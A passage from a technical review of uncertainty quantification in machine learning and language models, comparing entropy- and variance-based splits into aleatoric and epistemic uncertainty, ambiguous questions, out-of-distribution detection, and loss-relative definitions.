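| 1 head in 20 tosses | 0.079 | 0.0036 | 0.284 | 0.0209 |

After n tosses, the epistemic variance is 1/(n + 2) of the aleatoric variance, so the two variances have a rank correlation of 1 among coins with the same number of tosses. Mutual information depends mostly on the number of tosses, so it is nearly the same for both coins although their noise is very different. In the earlier linear regression example with a flat prior, more noise also raises the epistemic variance but not the mutual information.

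This suggests that entropy should give less overlap than variance, yet the high correlations on ImageNet came from entropy. One possible cause is that approximate posteriors spread in the wrong way. Suppose the members of an ensemble differ by about the same amount at every input in their log-odds, with variance σ². For small differences,

$$\mathrm{Var}_\theta[p]\approx\sigma^2\,[p(1-p)]^2,\qquad I(y;\theta)\approx\tfrac12\,\sigma^2\,p(1-p).$$

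Both measures then rise and fall with p(1 − p), as aleatoric uncertainty does, regardless of how much training data there is near each input. With σ = 0.5, the mutual information would be 0.031 nats at p = 0.5 and 0.006 at p = 0.95. An exact posterior avoids this because, for the same number of tosses, the log-odds of a lopsided coin are less certain than those of a fair one. This explanation is a conjecture, but if it is right, switching between entropy and variance would not remove the overlap.

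Direct comparisons are scarce. Hofman, Sale and Hüllermeier (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification with Proper Scoring Rules*, computed mutual information and label-wise epistemic variance from the same predictions of classifiers trained on CIFAR-10. They used three approximations to the posterior and three sets of unfamiliar images. Mutual information detected the unfamiliar images slightly better in all nine combinations, with AUROCs between 0.829 and 0.872 and a lead of at most 0.013. *Reducing Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty through Multi-modal Data Acquisition* (2025) also applied both decompositions to classifiers. *A systematic evaluation of uncertainty quantification techniques in deep learning* (2025) cites evidence that the parts given by the law of total variance are also significantly correlated.

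No language model study appears to have measured the overlap between epistemic and aleatoric estimates under both the entropy and variance decompositions on the same predictions. Jayasekera and colleagues present regression plots without correlations between the two parts, and the study of written reasoning by Grünefeld and colleagues doesn't include an entropy-based epistemic estimate.

### Questions with more than one right answer

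Most tests of uncertainty in language models use questions with a single correct answer, for which the aleatoric part is zero. Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Certainty*, tested what happens without this restriction. They compare the model's distribution over answers, p, with the true distribution, p*:

$$\underbrace{-\sum_y p^*(y)\ln p(y)}_{\text{total}}=\underbrace{H[p^*]}_{\text{aleatoric}}+\underbrace{D_{\mathrm{KL}}[p^*\,\|\,p]}_{\text{epistemic}} .$$

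Their epistemic term is the model's actual error. Mutual information, by contrast, is the error that the model should expect given its posterior.

If only one answer is correct, the epistemic term reduces to −ln p(correct answer), and entropy is a good guide to it because of two theorems. The first is that high entropy guarantees a large epistemic term. With two possible answers and an entropy of at least 0.5 nats, neither answer can have a probability above 0.80, so the epistemic term is at least −ln 0.80 = 0.22 nats.

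The second theorem says that low entropy makes a small error likely, provided that the model is accurate on average. Let δ be a threshold on the entropy, γ the lowest probability that the favourite answer can have when the entropy is at most δ, and $\bar L$ the model's average log-loss. Then

$$P\big(\text{error}\le-\ln\gamma\;\big|\;H[p]\le\delta\big)\ge1-\frac{\bar L}{-\ln(1-\gamma)\,P(H[p]\le\delta)} .$$

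Every confident mistake has a loss of at least −ln(1 − γ), so a model with a low average loss can't make many. For example, a threshold of δ = 0.325 nats gives γ = 0.9. If the average loss is 0.1 nats and half of all questions fall below the threshold, at least 91% of those questions have an error of 0.105 nats or less. The same argument applies to mutual information, because it can't exceed the entropy of the pooled prediction.

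Neither theorem holds when several answers can be right. For a question in the study about naming a princess in the film *Frozen*, the estimated true distribution is 0.67 for Elsa and 0.33 for Anna. A model that predicts exactly this has an entropy of 0.63 nats and no error. If Anna were the only correct answer, the same prediction would have an error of 1.11 nats. Tomov and colleagues prove that for every prediction over K answers, some true distribution makes the error zero and another makes it at least ln K. Therefore, no function of the prediction alone can measure the error.

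To test this on questions with known answer distributions, they took 468 questions from one existing dataset and 2,553 from another and counted how often each answer appeared with the question's keywords in the English Wikipedia. A second model checked that the text stated the fact. They call the resulting datasets MAQA∗ and AmbigQA∗. The next table gives the *concordance*, the probability that an estimator correctly ranks two questions by the model's error (0.5 is chance). The ranges cover six models with 8 to 14 billion parameters.

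| Estimator | TriviaQA (one right answer) | MAQA∗ | AmbigQA∗ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.73–0.91 | 0.52–0.59 | 0.57–0.67 |
| Mutual information across three models | 0.85–0.87 | 0.50–0.51 | 0.58–0.60 |
| Small network reading internal activity | 0.69–0.80 | 0.56–0.64 | 0.61–0.62 |

One method was designed for ambiguous questions and tests whether a wrong answer in the prompt sways the model. It did no better, scoring 0.53 to 0.60 on MAQA∗. Tomov and colleagues describe performance under ambiguity as close to random. That description fits the results on MAQA∗, but some signal remained on AmbigQA∗.

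The result for entropy is convincing because the proof and the data agree. The case against mutual information is weaker. Tomov and colleagues prove that mutual information can be high when the error is zero, for instance when each model is certain of a different answer and the true distribution is an even mixture of those answers. But if the true distribution were a random draw from the posterior, the average error would equal the mutual information. The near-chance scores may therefore arise because three different language models are a poor substitute for a posterior.

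The true distributions are also debatable. A model that always answered "heat" when asked for one component of the fire triangle would always be right, yet its epistemic uncertainty would be infinite because it gives fuel and oxygen no probability. Tomov and colleagues reply that an ideal model would reproduce the frequencies in its training data, but they acknowledge that nobody has shown that language models come close to doing so. Counts from two other text collections gave similar distributions.

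They suggest building uncertainty into training, for example by having models predict several answers jointly, because joint predictions can distinguish the rabbit-or-duck drawing from a lack of data. *From Answers to Interpretations* (2026) instead estimates ambiguity from the possible readings of a question, without looking at the answers. Answers can mislead because two different readings may happen to have the same answer, which hides a real ambiguity, and two equivalent readings may get different answers, which suggests a false one. The paper reports better detection of ambiguous questions with much less computation.

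### Detecting unfamiliar questions

Jayasekera and colleagues tested their decomposition on three question-answering datasets, turned into yes/no tasks: BoolQA, HotpotQA and PubMedQA, which is about medical research. They gave Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct 15 examples from one dataset in the prompt and tested it on questions from that dataset and one of the others. They used the entropy version and calculated AUROC to measure how well each score separated unfamiliar from familiar questions.

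| Familiar dataset | Unfamiliar dataset | Total | Epistemic |
|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQA | HotpotQA | 0.355 | 0.600 |
| HotpotQA | BoolQA | 0.712 | 0.780 |
| HotpotQA | PubMedQA | 0.754 | 0.775 |
| PubMedQA | HotpotQA | 0.382 | 0.483 |
| BoolQA | PubMedQA | 0.570 | 0.395 |
| PubMedQA | BoolQA | 0.679 | 0.471 |

Epistemic uncertainty did better than total uncertainty in four of the six cases and worse in two. Their average scores are almost equal, at 0.584 and 0.575 respectively. With 120 test questions, the sampling error of each figure is about 0.05, so the difference between 0.754 and 0.775 means little.

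Several AUROCs are below 0.5, which means that familiar questions tended to get higher uncertainty scores than unfamiliar ones. This can happen if one dataset is harder than the other. If a score depended only on the question, not the examples in the prompt, swapping the roles of the two datasets would turn an AUROC of 0.7 into 0.3. The two would average 0.5, so the amount by which the actual average exceeds 0.5 roughly measures how sensitive the score is to familiarity.

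For BoolQA and HotpotQA, the average is 0.53 for total uncertainty and 0.69 for epistemic uncertainty. For HotpotQA and PubMedQA, the averages are 0.57 and 0.63. In these two pairs, total uncertainty mostly reflects dataset difficulty, and the decomposition removes part of that effect. For BoolQA and PubMedQA, however, the averages are 0.62 and 0.43, so the decomposition lost a signal that total uncertainty contained.

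As a baseline, they varied the example sets in the prompt and treated the results as an ensemble. The ensemble's epistemic part outperformed its total uncertainty in only two of the six cases. The variational method therefore improved on this baseline, but it did not reliably separate the two kinds of uncertainty on real questions.

### The objection that the categories are ill-defined

Poor separation might come from the categories as well as the estimators. Bickford Smith and colleagues argue in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) that researchers use the two terms for too many quantities. "Aleatoric" has been used for four quantities that can all differ: the entropy of the training data, the entropy of the evaluation data, the average entropy under each hypothesis, and the entropy that the model's predictions would have after unlimited data.

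Similarly, mutual information is only an estimate of the uncertainty that more data would remove, though it is often described as the actual reduction. In the earlier example, a coin is two-headed with probability 0.9 and fair with probability 0.1, and the mutual information is 0.129 nats. Unlimited tosses would lower the entropy of the next toss by 0.199 nats if the coin is two-headed and raise it by 0.495 nats if it is fair. The estimate is right on average if the posterior is right, but with little data the posterior may be badly wrong.

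Bickford Smith and colleagues measured this error in simple models where exact inference is possible. With little data, mutual information was a rough estimate of the long-run reduction in uncertainty. It was closer to the information one more observation would actually provide about the parameters, which may be why it works well for choosing training data. They explain the correlations on ImageNet similarly, saying that an estimate of aleatoric uncertainty is itself uncertain when data are limited.

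The review on ICLR Blogposts adds cases where it is disputed whether uncertainty is aleatoric or epistemic. If the true relationship is curved and the model can only fit straight lines, some error remains however much data it gets. This error is aleatoric under some definitions, because more data can't reduce it, and epistemic under others, because a better class of models could. Similarly, when a user leaves out a detail, the uncertainty is irreducible given the conversation so far, but a chatbot could remove it by asking. The review cites the engineers Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen, who concluded that the two labels only indicate which uncertainties a modeller intends to reduce.

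### Finer sources of uncertainty

Some researchers would replace the two categories with a longer list. *The Origins of Stochasticity* (2026) calls the two-way split "too crude" for language models because developers can't use it to trace uncertainty to a stage of generation. The review on ICLR Blogposts cites a list of eleven sources of uncertainty in language processing, and *Position* argues against using only the two categories for language model agents.

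*The Anatomy of Uncertainty in LLMs* measures three sources of uncertainty separately, varying one thing at a time and keeping the rest fixed. It uses five paraphrases of the question to measure input ambiguity, five fine-tuned copies of the model to measure knowledge gaps, and five repeated samples to measure decoding randomness. Each score is the semantic entropy of the resulting answers. On TriviaQA, the ambiguity score predicted Gemma 3 27B's errors with an AUROC of 0.761, the decoding score with 0.636, and the knowledge score with 0.498, which is about chance. On school mathematics problems, none of the three scores exceeded 0.5 for that model.

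The chance-level result is surprising because wrong answers to factual questions usually involve missing knowledge, and knowledge gaps are the closest of the three sources to epistemic uncertainty. The fine-tuned copies probably made the same mistakes, while in the study by Tomov and colleagues, three different models ranked errors on the same dataset with a concordance of at least 0.85. Dividing uncertainty into more sources therefore depends on what the researcher varies as much as the two-way split does. The three scores also don't add up to a total, and the paper presents them as a diagnostic tool.

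For agents, Lin and colleagues keep the two classical categories and add three.

| Source | Example | Possible response |
|---|---|---|
| Aleatoric | An instruction with several valid readings | Ask the user |
| Epistemic | A missing or outdated fact | Look it up or defer |
| Tools and environment | An unreliable data service | Repeat the query or check elsewhere |
| Accumulated | An early error that affects later steps | Re-plan or go back |
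| Between agents | Agents that agree because they share an error | Weigh claims and keep dissenting views |

The third row blurs the distinction between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty, because noise in one response from a data service is irreducible at that moment, but the agent can reduce it by querying again. Accumulated uncertainty depends on how errors are related across steps. If an agent must complete two steps that each succeed half the time, multiplying the probabilities gives a 25% chance of success. The true chance is 50% if the steps always succeed or fail together, and zero if one succeeds exactly when the other fails. Neither the entropy nor the variance decomposition can capture this dependence when applied to each step separately.

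### Making the split relative to a loss and a model

The split can be well defined if the researcher states what it is relative to. Bickford Smith and colleagues give such a definition themselves, starting from a decision and a loss function $\ell(a,y)$, the cost of action a when the outcome is y. The uncertainty of a prediction $p_n$ made after n observations is the lowest expected loss available:

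$$h[p_n]=\min_a\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p_n}\big[\ell(a,y)\big].$$

As shown earlier, h is the variance under squared error and the entropy under log-loss. The reducible part is then the expected fall in h as data accumulate without limit:

$$\underbrace{h[p_n]}_{\text{total}}=\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[h[p_\infty]\big]}_{\text{irreducible}}+\underbrace{h[p_n]-\mathbb{E}\big[h[p_\infty]\big]}_{\text{reducible}} .$$

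The loss, the method that turns data into predictions, and the policy for collecting data together determine the result. The answers in the disputed cases above therefore depend on how these three are specified. The error from fitting a straight line to a curve is irreducible if the method can fit only straight lines, but reducible if it can switch to curves. The uncertainty from a missing detail in a conversation is reducible if the policy lets the chatbot ask for it.

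The definition has a practical limit because nobody has unlimited data. Bickford Smith and colleagues therefore recommend estimating how much a realistic amount of new data would reduce the loss, instead of focusing on the split between epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty.

Uncertainty measures can also be derived from other losses. Hofman and colleagues use the zero-one loss, which counts wrong labels. The epistemic part of their measure is zero when every hypothesis gives the same label the highest probability. Suppose two equally likely hypotheses put the probability of heads at 0.6 and 0.9. The mutual information is 0.063 nats and the epistemic variance is 0.0225, but the zero-one measure is 0 because learning which hypothesis is right would not change the predicted label.

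They also prove that a system that may decline to answer should rank cases by total uncertainty, computed with the same loss that scores its errors. For yes/no questions, all three losses give the same ranking by total uncertainty, so the choice of loss affects this ranking only when there are more than two possible answers.

Even when the loss and model are stated, the model can be wrong. *Subjective Risk Decomposition* uses a separate bias term for the gap between the model's probabilities and reality. Take the lines that predict N(0,1) and N(2,1), and suppose the true mean is 5 and the noise variance is 1. The model's best guess is 1, with an expected squared error of 2 under the model and 17 in reality. Neither decomposition can detect this difference, because both use only the model's hypotheses, which exclude the truth. Detecting it requires comparing predictions with real outcomes.
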